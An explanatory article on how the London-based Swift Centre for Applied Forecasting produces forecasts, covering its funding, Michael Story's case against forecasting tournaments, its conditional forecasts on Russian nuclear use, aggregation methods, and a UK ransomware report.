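# How the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting makes and presents its forecasts

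## The Swift Centre, its forecasters and the problem it set out to solve

The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting is a London organisation that pays experienced forecasters to estimate the probabilities of future events and explain their estimates for decision-makers. Michael Story founded it in 2022. He is a superforecaster, one of a small group of people with unusually good scores in forecasting contests, and was previously managing director of Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' forecasts. The British magazine UnHerd published some of the Centre's first work, under titles like "Will you catch monkeypox?" and "Will India and Pakistan go to war?", which UnHerd's *Swift Centre Forecasters* page still lists. Much of the Centre's work since then has been private. The Swift Centre's *Client Case Studies* name three clients: Google DeepMind, Metrea Aerospace, and Open Nuclear Network,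 which works on nuclear risk.

Story has a background in forecasting tournaments but thinks most organisations shouldn't run one. The Centre is his attempt at a better alternative, so its method is hard to follow without knowing what a tournament does.

### Tournaments, superforecasters and the Brier score

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for many questions that will be settled by a set date, and the organisers rank them by accuracy once the outcomes are known. The best-known team to enter one is the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led from 2011. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the tournament. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and found that some of them were accurate year after year. It called roughly the top 2% "superforecasters". Good Judgment Inc., its commercial successor,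 has since extended the title to people who qualified under its own rules.

Two habits matter a lot for this kind of accuracy. One is starting from a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. If governments in some position have fallen in 4 cases out of 40, a forecaster starts near 10% and then asks what is different this time. The other is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. About a fifth of the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 20% should happen. Calibration errors can be limited to one subject. Story used to think that his fellow forecasters consistently underrated Russia's willingness to act aggressively, so he raised their estimate by 10%. He says this worked well and that everybody has since caught on.

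Tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. For N questions, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance scores (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not happen and (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

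A single score of 0.64 is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 20% chance should sometimes happen. If every event in a series has a 20% chance, someone who always says 20% will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 in the long run. Someone who always says 40% will average 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20, which is worse by only 0.04. Over ten independent questions, luck typically moves the gap between them by about 0.05, enough to hide the difference in skill. Over a hundred questions, that figure drops to about 0.016.

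This is why picking out good forecasters takes so much machinery. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers who have the resources to start with thousands of people, pose at least 100 questions that resolve within the following six to nine months, and then keep the top 2%. ("Resolution" is the settling of a question by a rule and a source fixed in advance.)

Calibration Ledger, a website that collects accuracy figures, lists the superforecasters' mean score in the IARPA tournament as about 0.25, against 0.37 for a control group. The site has not recomputed this figure. The project's researchers probably added the squared gaps for both answers, yes and no, which doubles every score on a two-way question. Halved, the scores are about 0.125 and 0.185, a respectable lead for the superforecasters. Without halving, the superforecasters would seem to have done no better than someone who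 answered 50% to everything, which earns 0.25 on the halved scale.

### Money

The Centre's launch money was supposed to come from the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's foundation. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) lists $2 million for the launch, including pay for a director and a team of expert forecasters. The Centre then planned to forecast trends from the charts of Our World in Data, a website of global statistics, along with other topics relevant to the long-term future, and to concentrate on explaining the "why" of each estimate. Its later work kept to this emphasis on explanation more than it kept to the charts.

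The award was one of the larger ones in a scheme called regranting. The fund gave more than a hundred outsiders their own budgets and by default approved the grants they recommended, after a check for harms and conflicts of interest that typically took no more than 72 hours. The award therefore shows that one of these outsiders liked the idea, but it is not much evidence that anyone examined the method.

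By 11 July 2022 the Centre had published two reports, one on monkeypox and one on Ukraine, according to *Mantic Monday 7/11/22* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Four months later its funder collapsed. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the Future Fund's staff announced their resignation the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). In their farewell post, Beckstead and colleagues told grantees that they could no longer support them. Some researchers never received money that the fund had promised, while others were trying to return the money they had received before anyone could order them to.

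It is unclear how much of the $2 million reached the Centre, or whether it returned any. In 2026 a former number-one forecaster on the play-money prediction site Manifold wrote in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that the Centre had received millions of dollars for research and teaching. James Newport, the Centre's executive director, replied that it had not, and that most of its earnings came from projects for organisations that wanted forecasts for their own decisions. The forecaster accepted the correction. This exchange suggests that the Centre never got the whole Future Fund grant, or did not keep it, but Newport gave no figure for that money, so the inference could be wrong.

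The later grants on record are far smaller. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, reports on its *Swift Centre Forecasting Workshops* page that it gave $200,000 for workshops with UK policymakers and a public report on their content. Its *Swift Centre Alternative Protein Forecasting* page lists a $115,200 contract for forecasts about substitutes for animal products. Open Philanthropy classed the contract as "experimental", its term for contracts that it vets less than usual.

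### People

Story was still director in late 2023. Newport, who now runs the Centre, has a background mostly in government policy. By his own account, he was a senior policy adviser at HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, where he led on the economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine and was also head of development policy. He was head of strategy at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, and head of policy at ControlAI, a campaign group on AI risk. For his master's dissertation at University College London, he ran an experiment on whether Bayesian reasoning (updating a probability step by step as evidence arrives) could make British officials better forecasters. He also co-founded Looking for Growth, a political movement.

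In its standard description, which UnHerd carries, the Centre calls its forecasters an experienced and accurate panel that includes Good Judgment Project superforecasters and professionals from the financial industry. Its exhibitor entry for London Tech Week, *Swift Centre*, also mentions former diplomats, military veterans, AI researchers and winners of The Economist's annual forecasting contest. At least one member has a main job elsewhere.

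None of these descriptions gives the size of the panel, the score a newcomer needs, or the pay. Other programmes publish such details. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Pro Forecasters* page offers $200 a month for eight to ten hours of forecasting ($20 to $25 an hour) and invites applications from people who have shown skill on sites such as Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The Swift Centre's clients may well learn more in private, but outsiders have to judge the panel's quality largely by its members' titles.

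Those titles carry information. A superforecaster from the original project earned a rank in a known contest, scored on a known measure. The Centre's claim that its forecasters are in the "top 1%" is weaker, because a percentage needs a population and a score behind it, and without a stated measure the phrase is advertising. The top 1% of everyone who has opened an account on a forecasting site would be a different group from the top 1% of people who answered a hundred questions.

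### Story's case against running a tournament

In January 2022 Story complained on Twitter that, after years of forecasting and more than a thousand answered questions, it was "surprisingly hard" to find a forecast that had changed what someone did and brought them a real benefit. He gave the full argument in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, and returned to it in *Michael Story on Making Useful Forecasts*, a late 2023 interview whose host forecasts for the Centre. He mainly criticises the forecasting schemes that organisations run among their own staff. These are either tournaments or prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price is treated as the event's probability.

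Few organisations have adopted these schemes, and most of those that did have dropped them. Researchers who looked at large intelligence agencies blamed bureaucratic politics, leaders with no interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how accurate the platforms are. Story grants that all of this goes on. But he suspects that forecasters like the explanation because it makes the failure somebody else's fault. He regularly meets leaders who are keen to start a tournament, and he nearly always advises them against it. He also points to the institutions that tried forecasting and gave it up. They evidently had no cultural horror of probabilities, so presumably the information was not worth what it cost them. (This is a little quick, since one enthusiastic executive can launch a scheme that the rest of the building never wanted.)

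His central complaint is that tournament organisers drift towards questions nobody can dispute afterwards, because tournaments need players and players want a fair contest. His example is whether North Korea will test-launch an intercontinental missile that flies more than 900 miles before 31 October 2024. The leader wanted to know how worried to be about North Korea, or what to do about it. The two overlap somewhat, but the tournament gains accuracy on the missile question by giving up relevance to the leader's, and that may be a bad trade. The difficulty goes beyond tournaments, because anyone who wants to score a forecast, including the Swift Centre, needs a question with a definite answer.

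Another problem is that someone has to think of the question. Decision makers more often have "a vague sense of concern" about some country, Story says, than a list of specific worries that need probabilities. The most valuable forecast is often a warning about something that nobody had on a list, and a system that only answers the questions put to it cannot give that warning. By the time someone has seen enough of a danger to write a precise question about it, it may be too late.

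Story also thinks people misremember the purpose of the Good Judgment Project, which was to study forecasters. It found that some people are consistently accurate, and it identified techniques that make others more accurate. Participants spent years on the forecasts, but these come up only in anecdotes about the people who made them. A company that runs a tournament should likewise expect to learn which employees are calibrated, who works better in a team, and who changes their mind sensibly. This is useful if the company wanted to rank its staff's judgement, but it doesn't help much with next year's plans.

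The price is also high. An organisation needs a platform, a project lead to keep people interested, a prize fund or some other mechanism to make the market work, and a lot of time to write and check questions. Story puts the minimum at six figures. He does not break the sum down, and he now sells an alternative, so the figure is best read as an experienced practitioner's estimate.

Most people do not enjoy forecasting. The users of public forecasting sites are unusual, and largely the same people use each site, so there are fewer of them than there seem to be. Story compares forecasting with gambling, where the most popular product is the lottery, which does not reward effort. A firm of 100,000 can manage because it needs only its hundred or so keenest employees, but at that rate a firm of 1,000 would find only one.

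Opening markets to outsiders does not solve the problem. Story says in the interview that traders have to get something out of a market and are not there to inform anyone, though people propose markets because the information seems to come free. Nearly everyone who has run a corporate market tells him that staff will trade for fun on amusing topics but hardly trade on a merger or next quarter's results. He also rejects the common American view that legalisation would fix this. Prediction markets are legal in Britain, and the unusual ones on Betfair Exchange, a large betting site, attract very little trade.

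If Story meant by his Betfair argument that few people would ever want to trade on events, he was wrong. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* reports that by 2026 the American exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket each had monthly volumes in the tens of billions of dollars. But the same essay criticises the markets for offering odds on every basketball player's statistics and on bitcoin's next five minutes. Story seems right so far that what traders enjoy betting on doesn't match what a decision maker needs to know.

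### What he keeps, and what he proposes

Story still thinks tournaments and markets are useful when people have strong reasons to lie or when emotion has distorted their judgment. A penalty for being wrong deters many of the liars from entering and, over time, weeds out people who are sincerely mistaken. He gives the example of disease outbreaks, when the public is frightened, institutions are protecting themselves, politics limits what people can say, and hardly anyone is simply trying to describe the risk. In those conditions, he would accept some poorly targeted questions in return for honest answers.

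Story would also use tournaments to find talent. He compares them to the ancient Olympics and to jousting, which showed who could fight but not how to conduct a battle. He recalls that during the Covid pandemic his superforecaster friends were right early about a good deal, including masks, airborne spread and the arrival of vaccines. When British politicians were telling journalists that the health minister was deluded to expect a vaccine soon, one of those friends, Jonny Kitson, was telling people to plan for it. Most of this advice reached people through Twitter, private briefings and group chats, outside the official platforms. These recollections explain what Story was trying to reproduce, but they are thin evidence, because friends' good calls are easier to remember than their bad ones and remarks in a group chat aren't given Brier scores.

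Story, who admits that he is "talking my own book", proposes taking forecasters whom tournaments have already picked out and letting them work more like advisers. The panel gets one large topic, such as whether Russia will use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine and what would follow if it did. The forecasters work out the subquestions themselves, give probabilities for the Centre to combine, and write comments explaining their reasoning. They emphasise conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens, because decision makers' own questions tend to take that form. Story wants the result to be as close as possible to well-calibrated people explaining how they see the matter. He also wants the forecasters to "hug very close to decision makers", so that they know which options are open, and the work to be cheap enough that clients will pay for it.

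A small paid panel deals with the shortage of enthusiasts, and the client doesn't have to pay for a platform or a prize fund. Letting the panel write its own subquestions should make the forecasts more relevant to the client's concerns, and it gives the forecasters some room to raise dangers the client has missed. But somebody else has usually chosen the topic, so a client who asks about Russia will not get a warning about a pandemic.

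## From a broad worry to a group estimate

In October 2022 the Centre published two reports on the risk that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and together they show how it turns a topic into a numerical estimate. Ukraine had recently retaken much of the ground it lost early in the year, Russia was drafting hundreds of thousands of men, and Vladimir Putin had discussed using nuclear weapons. According to UnHerd's *Will Putin use WMDs* (2022), the Centre had asked fifteen forecasters about chemical and biological weapons, attacks outside Ukraine and the chances of a ceasefire for its July report on the war. Neither October report gives the size of the panel.

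### The headline question and its conditions

The Centre first turned the worry into a question with a deadline, asking whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in Europe as an act of hostility before 30 April 2023. In the version that UnHerd (2022) republished on 17 October, the median forecast was 9%, and individual forecasts ranged from about 5% to 20%. According to an October 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, Samotsvety, another team of top forecasters, gave 16% for Russian use of a nuclear weapon in Ukraine over the following year, and Metaculus users gave about 7%. The periods differ, but the Centre's estimate was clearly higher than Metaculus's and probably a little lower than Samotsvety's.

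A 9% risk over seven months is hard to compare with the risk in the weeks after some particular event. So the Centre converted it into a monthly figure, on the assumption that the danger was the same throughout. If the chance of getting through all seven months is 91%, the chance of getting through one is the seventh root of that, and the monthly risk is

1 − (1 − 0.09)^(1/7) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3%.

Dividing 9 by 7 gives almost the same answer, because the risks are small. The forecasters were describing an exceptional period. The Centre pointed out that if the danger always stayed at this level, the world would have less than a 20% chance of getting through a decade without a nuclear explosion.

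The Centre then asked pairs of questions about milestones in the war. For example, how likely was Ukraine to retake a particular city before 1 April 2023, and if it did, how likely was a nuclear detonation in the following 30 days? The 1 April deadline left room for those 30 days before the headline question closed. Four pairs were about cities and two were about whole regions.

| Ukraine retakes | Chance of this | Nuclear risk in the next 30 days | Compared with 1.3% |
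|---|---|---|---|
| Sievierodonetsk | 71% | 3.3% | 2.5 times |
| Melitopol | 48% | 5.1% | 3.9 times |
| Chaplynka | 44% | 5.5% | 4.2 times |
| Mariupol | 21% | 1.6% | 1.2 times |
| Kherson and Zaporizhia regions | 31% | 3.2% | 2.5 times |
| Donetsk and Luhansk regions | 18% | 1.2% | 0.9 times |

The chance of a detonation following Ukraine's capture of a city depends on both columns. Chaplynka has the highest risk, but Ukraine had less than an even chance of retaking it. Multiplying the two figures gives a 2.4% chance that Ukraine retakes Chaplynka and a detonation follows within a month. For Sievierodonetsk, where the risk is lower but Ukraine had a better chance of success, the product is 2.3%. These products can't be added because Ukraine might take two cities in the same month.

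The panel put the risk for Mariupol barely above the benchmark, although its loss might seem the most provocative because the city was deep behind Russian lines and a symbol of Ukrainian resistance. The forecasters reasoned that Ukraine could only reach Mariupol if the Russian lines had collapsed, and that a Russia prepared to use a nuclear weapon would have used it before then. They reasoned the same way about Donetsk and Luhansk. One forecaster still thought losing Mariupol would be a devastating blow to Putin and didn't want to rule out nuclear use.

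Each figure covers only the month after one event and leaves out the risk from the events leading up to it, so the low figures do not show that a long Ukrainian advance would be safe. For example, the panel put the risk at 1.2% after Ukraine cleared the Luhansk region, but Ukraine would first have to retake Sievierodonetsk, a city in that region, and the panel put the risk after that at 3.3%.

The Centre also asked whether Putin would leave office. The panel put the chance at 10.5%, though one forecaster said 38%, and put the nuclear risk in the month after his departure at 2%. The Centre defined a coup attempt as an attempt to remove Putin that led to more than five arrests, so that someone could later check whether one had happened. The panel gave this a 15% chance but disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the nuclear risk. Some forecasters thought a coup attempt would make Putin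 edgy, and others thought it would make him more careful.

James Newport still describes the method in roughly these terms in Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* (2025), where he presents conditional forecasting as a way to break nuclear conflict into "precursor events". He adds that the Centre's forecasts on India and Pakistan, and on Israel and Iran, informed responses within 12 hours.

### What would follow a detonation

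The Centre ended its first report by asking what would happen after a detonation, and returned to the question about three weeks later. This time the forecasters suggested important events that might follow, and the Centre reviewed and refined these into 14 questions, according to its report *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon*. Twelve required probabilities, and two required estimates of the size of the American and Russian economies.

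This partly answers Story's complaint that somebody has to think of the question. One of the 14 questions was about the Montreux Convention, which lets Turkey close the straits into the Black Sea to warships. An official with a general worry about nuclear war might well not think to ask about it. The panel gave a 35% chance that the convention would be scrapped within 90 days of a detonation, about thirty times the chance it gave without one.

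The panel also answered the headline question again, and its estimate fell from 9% to about 4%. Part of the fall was automatic, because less time was left for the event to happen. But at a constant risk of 1.3% a month, three weeks would only lower the estimate from 9% to about 8%, so the rest came from forecasters changing their minds. One argued that a leader who had mobilised hundreds of thousands of troops and was bombing Ukraine's power system did not seem to have run out of conventional options. The mobilisation had started before the first forecast, so the panel was partly reinterpreting old evidence.

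For nearly every consequence, the Centre published one estimate assuming a detonation and another assuming none. The events below are a selection, and the forecast window is 90 days except for Taiwan.

| Event | After a detonation | Without one | Individual estimates after a detonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A NATO country enters Ukraine or its airspace offensively | 58% | 0.6% | 1% to 90% |
| The US strikes Russian military assets outside Russia | 51% | not given | 10% to 90% |
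| Putin leaves office | 44% | 4.2% | 10% to 79% |
| The US makes a nuclear strike on Russia | 11% | close to zero | not given |
| A US–Russia nuclear war kills at least a million people | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.25% to 10% |
| War across the Taiwan Strait by 2027 | 21% | 26% | not given |

A reader can multiply these conditional estimates by the headline estimate. The panel estimated a 4.3% chance of a first detonation and, if that happened, a 5% chance of a war with a million deaths, so the chance of reaching that war by this route was about 0.2%. This figure is only approximate, because the rules of probability that apply to one person's estimates don't have to hold for a group's. The forecaster with the middle estimate on the first question may be far from the middle on the second.

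The 58% for NATO entry needs more careful reading than the others, because one forecaster said 90% and another said 1%. The panel could have reached 58% if most forecasters thought NATO's entry was about 50% likely, or if one camp was nearly sure NATO would come in and the other was nearly sure it wouldn't. The Centre gave only the highest and lowest estimates, so readers can't tell which was the case.

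The distinction matters to planners. They may only be able to prepare for both outcomes if everybody is unsure, but if the panel has split, it would help to know why. American and European officials had suggested that a nuclear detonation would bring a military response, and the forecasters recognised that this could be a bluff to deter Russia. Evidence about whether the officials were bluffing could change several estimates substantially.

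Some of the disagreement may also have been about what the question meant. Two forecasters could agree about what NATO would do and still give very different probabilities if they disagreed about what counts as entering Ukraine. One forecaster imagined the West attacking only whatever had launched the weapon, such as a ship. Whether that would count depends on where the ship is and how the aircraft get there.

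A single forecaster's number can have the same problem. The panel expected American GDP of $23.5 trillion in 2023 with no detonation. One forecaster gave a lower estimate for GDP after a detonation because they saw a 10% chance of full-scale nuclear war, which would "probably" put GDP at zero, and otherwise expected a fall of about 4%. From the panel's starting point, that averages out at $20.3 trillion, but the forecaster expected GDP to be either about $22.6 trillion or, less probably, zero.

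### Turning the estimates into one figure

The Centre called the first headline figure a median and most of the other figures in the two reports "aggregate" forecasts. Neither report explains how the Centre calculated the aggregates. *A Close Presidential Race*, the Centre's October 2024 report on the American election, mentions a median in passing but doesn't state a rule either. The Centre may have used the median throughout. If it didn't, some of the drop from 9% to 4% could come from a change of method.

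Suppose five forecasters give 5%, 6%, 9%, 12% and 20%. The median is the middle estimate, 9%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 10.4%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and turns the result back into a probability, here 9.3%.

The choice of method makes little difference for estimates like these, but it matters more when one forecaster is far from the rest. If the highest forecaster says 40% instead of 20%, the median stays at 9%, while the mean rises to 14.4% and the geometric mean of odds to 11.1%. If instead the lowest forecaster says 0.1%, the mean falls only to 9.4%, but the geometric mean of odds drops to 4.4%. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to estimates close to 0% or 100%, and a single estimate of 0% would make the group estimate zero. The median doesn't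 change in either case, which is useful if the outlying forecaster was careless, but a drawback if they knew something the others didn't.

On the NATO question, the method of combining forecasts could have changed the group estimate a lot. An invented panel of 1%, 30%, 58%, 80% and 90% has the same range and median (58%) as the actual panel, but its mean is 52% and its geometric mean of odds is 42%. A reader might well prepare differently for 58% than for 42%, though both come from the same five forecasts.

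Averaging has a good record. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) reports that a simple average of all the forecasts in his contest scored at the 95th percentile of participants. Mathematically, the mean forecast's Brier score can never be worse than the average of the members' Brier scores. The median has no such guarantee, though it often scores just as well.

Alexander is less sure that this carries over to sharply split panels. He cites an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together eleven superforecasters who doubted that AI would destroy humanity and eleven experts who were very worried about it. The average sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The sceptics' estimates moved from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. With two equal camps like these, the median depends almost entirely on the two people whose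 estimates are closest to the gap. Alexander asks how often taking the median works on such questions, but doesn't have an answer.

### Do teams and training help?

Forecasters can also exchange evidence before anyone combines their estimates. The standard view from the Good Judgment Project is that this exchange and a short training in probability both improve accuracy. The project randomly assigned participants to groups, and those who had the training or worked in teams got better Brier scores.

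In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) re-examined the project's data, 414,168 scores from 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions, and objected to how the project scored forecasters. Questions stayed open for an average of 112 days, but the ordinary Brier score averaged a person's errors only from the day of their first forecast, so anyone who waited until the answer was nearly obvious got a better score.

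They prefer a score that covers every day the question is open and gives later days more weight, since forecasting should get easier as evidence comes in. Day 1 has a weight of 1, day 2 a weight of 2, and so on:

weighted score = Σ (t × squared error on day t) / Σ t

The weighted score treats a day with no forecast as a forecast of 50%. For example, suppose a question is open for ten days and the event doesn't happen. One forecaster says 30% every day, while another says nothing for eight days and then says 10%. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster does better on the ordinary score (0.01 against 0.09) but worse on the weighted score (0.17 against 0.09).

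Schuler and colleagues still found a small benefit from training and from teams on the ordinary score, but none on the weighted score or the other scores that take timing into account. They used a very strict statistical threshold because they were testing 29 variables at once, so they could have missed a small benefit.

It's unclear how this applies to the Swift Centre, whose nuclear panel gave its estimates in rounds and couldn't wait months for a question to get easier. The Centre could still gain from training and teamwork if they made people more accurate on a given day. But if the trained people scored better partly because they picked easier moments to forecast, a panel like the Centre's wouldn't get that part of the gain.

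Teams of superforecasters had by far the strongest link with good scores on every measure, and the link was stronger on the weighted score than on the ordinary one. However, the project chose these people for their earlier accuracy rather than assigning them at random. The result is encouraging for an organisation that hires proven forecasters, but it can't show how much of the link is due to working in a team and how much is due to selection.

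Discussion can also make a group estimate less accurate. An average works best when people's mistakes differ, and people who have read each other's arguments may start to make the same ones. Neither nuclear report states whether the forecasters saw one another's estimates before giving their own. Clients can cause shared mistakes too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) describes a Good Judgment project on the origins of Covid in which the client questioned the superforecasters about their assessments and asked for their reactions to several studies. Within days, their probability of a natural origin fell from 73% to 67%, though it later rose most of the way back. The client may have given them good evidence, but Alexander saw that clients could bias the results this way. Story's wish to keep forecasters very close to decision makers creates the same risk.

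### A conditional forecast is not a causal one

In early 2024 the Centre published forecasts on the American presidential election and claimed that replacing Joe Biden wouldn't help the Democrats. The forecasters had given the Democrats a better chance if Biden was the candidate on election day than if he wasn't. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), Alexander objected that this isn't the same claim, because the Democrats might be more likely to replace Biden "in a world where things aren't going their way". He wasn't sure whether the Centre had simplified its question for the article or made a slight mistake.

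A made-up example with 100 versions of the election year, 50 good for the Democrats and 50 bad, shows how much the two claims can differ. In the good years, the Democrats keep Biden 45 times and replace him 5 times. In the bad years they panic more, and keep him 25 times and replace him 25 times. Biden has a 60% chance of winning in a good year and a 20% chance in a bad one, and a replacement's chance would be 5 percentage points higher in either.

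In this example, replacing Biden always helps. But the Democrats win in 46% of the years in which he stays, because most of those are good years, and in only 32% of the years in which he goes, because most of those are bad. A perfectly accurate panel would report that the party's chances are 14 points better with Biden. An adviser who took this as a reason to keep him would be recommending the worse choice.

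The real distortion was probably smaller. Later that year, in *Prediction Markets Suggest Replacing Biden* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guessed that the same problem made markets overrate Biden by a percentage point or two compared with other candidates. An error of that size still matters when the candidates are close. The Centre does not seem to have published a reply to his original objection.

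One way to avoid the problem is to choose a condition unrelated to how the campaign is going. In June 2024 Alexander asked the forecaster Nate Silver for the Democrats' chances if Biden died of natural causes the next day. Astral Codex Ten gives Silver's answer as 50%, compared with 40% to 45% normally. Bad polls wouldn't cause such a death, but it is an imperfect stand-in for a decision to withdraw because voters might react differently.

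The Centre's forecasters acknowledged this issue when they gave Putin a 44% chance of leaving office within 90 days of a detonation. They pointed out that using the weapon might itself suggest he was losing badly enough to be vulnerable at home. Some of the gap between 44% and 4.2% therefore reflects the defeat that would have led him to use it. The issue affects the NATO figures less, because it is hard to think of a hidden cause that would raise the chance of NATO's entry from 0.6% to 58% without the detonation causing most of the increase.

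None of this is a problem for a reader who only wants to know what to expect. In its October 2024 election report, the Swift Centre put the chance of weaker limits on power plant emissions at 84% if Donald Trump won and 19% if Kamala Harris did. On a separate question about taxing tips, one forecaster noted that if Trump won, Republicans would probably have taken the Senate too. An energy company planning for a Trump presidency wants the emissions forecast to take that into account, because it would probably face a Republican Senate as well.

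A government deciding what to do in Ukraine needs a different kind of estimate. Alexander had hoped in 2022 that officials would one day weigh the benefits of sending Ukraine a certain missile against a forecast of the added nuclear risk. The Centre's 5.5% for Chaplynka isn't suitable for this, because the city would be most likely to fall if the Russian army was already collapsing, so the figure combines the risk from that collapse with the risk from losing the city. Forecasters could get closer by estimating the nuclear risk if Washington sent the missile and if it did not, assuming the same battlefield conditions on a given day.

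## Written reasoning and presentation for decision makers

Most readers see the Centre's estimates in short written reports, such as *UK Ransomware forecasts* from April 2025. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays the attackers, who may also steal data and threaten to release it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, had warned that such attacks were rising. The Swift Centre's forecasters estimated how many attacks organisations would report to the NCSC in its reporting year, September 2024 to August 2025.

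### The layout of the ransomware report

The Centre put four takeaways first: reports of attacks would rise modestly, a week-long outage of critical infrastructure was unlikely, AI would not add much to the risk over the next few months, and poor data made all of this very uncertain. The estimates came later. Each question had a figure, a range, a link to an interactive chart, and a few paragraphs of reasons with anonymous quotations from the forecasters.

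| Question | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attacks reported to the NCSC in the year | 341 | 276 to 431 |
| An AI model recorded as solving 30% of the Cybench hacking test by the end of August | 39% | 20% to 55% |
| Attacks reported if a model does so | 353 | 286 to 446 |
| An attack that brings down critical infrastructure for a week or more | 13% | 4% to 25% |
| Average ransom payment | £976,000 | £649,000 to £1.6 million |

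The structure resembles that of the nuclear reports, with a headline question surrounded by possible causes and consequences. In its chart links, the Centre labels the number of attacks "question", the AI test "cause", the ransom payments "consequence" and the outage "related".

The table gives two kinds of range, and the Centre doesn't explain the difference. The ranges for attacks and payments are 80% confidence intervals, so the panel thought there was an 80% chance that the true figure would fall inside. A wide range here means that the forecasters were unsure. The ranges for the two probabilities, including that of an outage, seem to run from the lowest individual forecast to the highest, as in the nuclear reports, so a wide range would mean that the forecasters disagreed with each other.

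The panel's headline estimate of 341 reports is close to what repeating the latest growth rate would give. The NCSC received 297 reports in 2022–23 and 317 in 2023–24, a rise of 6.7%, and another rise of 6.7% would make 338. The panel's main contribution was the interval, which extends further above the estimate than below it. A smooth curve fitted to the estimate and the interval gives roughly a one in three chance that reports would fall below the 317 received in 2023–24. Someone who read only the takeaway about a modest increase probably wouldn't guess that the panel thought a fall that likely.

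### What the reasons add

Cybench has 40 tasks in which AI models must retrieve a particular piece of data from a server. OpenAI's o3-mini led its leaderboard in April 2025 with 22.5%, so a model needed to solve only three more tasks to reach 30%. One forecaster said this could happen by chance. The panel's 39% forecast looks oddly low for such a small improvement.

The explanation is in the comments, where several forecasters noted that the leaderboard's owners rarely updated it. One of them thought it 95% likely that a model capable of reaching 30% would exist by August, but gave only 45% on the question as written, because the owners might never record the result. Those figures imply a 47% chance (0.45/0.95) that a capable model's result would be recorded. If the whole panel had thought the same about the leaderboard, its 39% forecast would have implied an 82% chance that a capable model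 would exist. The Centre didn't ask for the two probabilities separately, so nobody can tell how likely the panel as a whole thought such a model was.

This also affects the estimate of 353 attacks if a model reached 30%. Compared with the headline figure of 341, that is an increase of only 12. The better comparison is with a year in which no model passed, which the Centre didn't publish. It can be worked out roughly from the other figures:

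341 ≈ 0.39 × 353 + 0.61 × x, so x ≈ 333

The gap is then about 20 attacks, which is still small. But the forecasters expected a small gap mainly because little time was left. Two-thirds of the reporting year had already passed, and a model might not reach 30% until the last week of that year. Another forecaster said that a model reaching 30% would mostly show how keen the leaderboard's owners were to update it. One member of the panel expected better AI to help attackers more than defenders. The takeaway about AI therefore covered only four months and one leaderboard, and it should not reassure a company planning for the next three years.

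Readers can follow an estimate almost from start to finish in the comments on infrastructure. The UK counts 13 sectors as critical, including water, energy, health and food. The forecasters considered six past attacks, starting with the 2017 WannaCry attack, which forced at least 80 NHS hospital trusts to cancel or divert services. One forecaster thought only four of the six would count as week-long outages. That is about 0.5 a year, so the base rate for the four months left was 0.5 × 4/12, or 17%.

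Another forecaster counted all six and got 22.8%. This is the answer if each of the 96 months from 2017 to 2024 had the same chance of an attack:

1 − (1 − 6/96)⁴ ≈ 0.228

With four attacks instead of six, the same formula gives 15.7%, so the two forecasters disagreed mainly about which attacks to count. Others on the panel thought these figures were much too high, because a week is a very long outage and only prominent cases become public. The panel's estimate of 13% is lower than both base rates.

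The forecasters disagreed about whether more attacks would raise or lower the average ransom payment. Some expected a lower average, since AI would make it worthwhile for less skilled criminals to attack small organisations that can't pay much. Another started from the same idea but pointed out that attacks and average payments seemed to have risen together. The data could hardly settle the disagreement, because there are so few attacks a year that a single huge payment can move the average. The British average had fallen from £1.5 million in 2023 to £870,000 in 2024. The Centre asked for separate estimates for a year with more than 317 attacks and a year with fewer, but its text gives only the overall figure.

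### From poor data to a recommendation

Forecasters complained about the evidence throughout. One asked what source would settle the outage question, because the NCSC's 2024 review contained no downtime figures. This is a serious objection, since nobody could score the forecast without such a source. The Centre published the objection beside the estimate, which at least warns the reader.

The Centre also used the complaints to recommend clearer reporting of attacks, and put the need for transparency in the report's title. Officials can act on this whether or not the forecasts are accurate. But the recommendation is vague, although the comments include several specific gaps in the NCSC's reporting. The NCSC gave no absolute totals for the years before 2022–23, did not separate attacks by states from those by ordinary criminals, and left it unclear which organisations counted as critical. The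 agency could more easily have accepted or refused a request for particular figures. It might well refuse to name every critical organisation, since attackers could use the list too.

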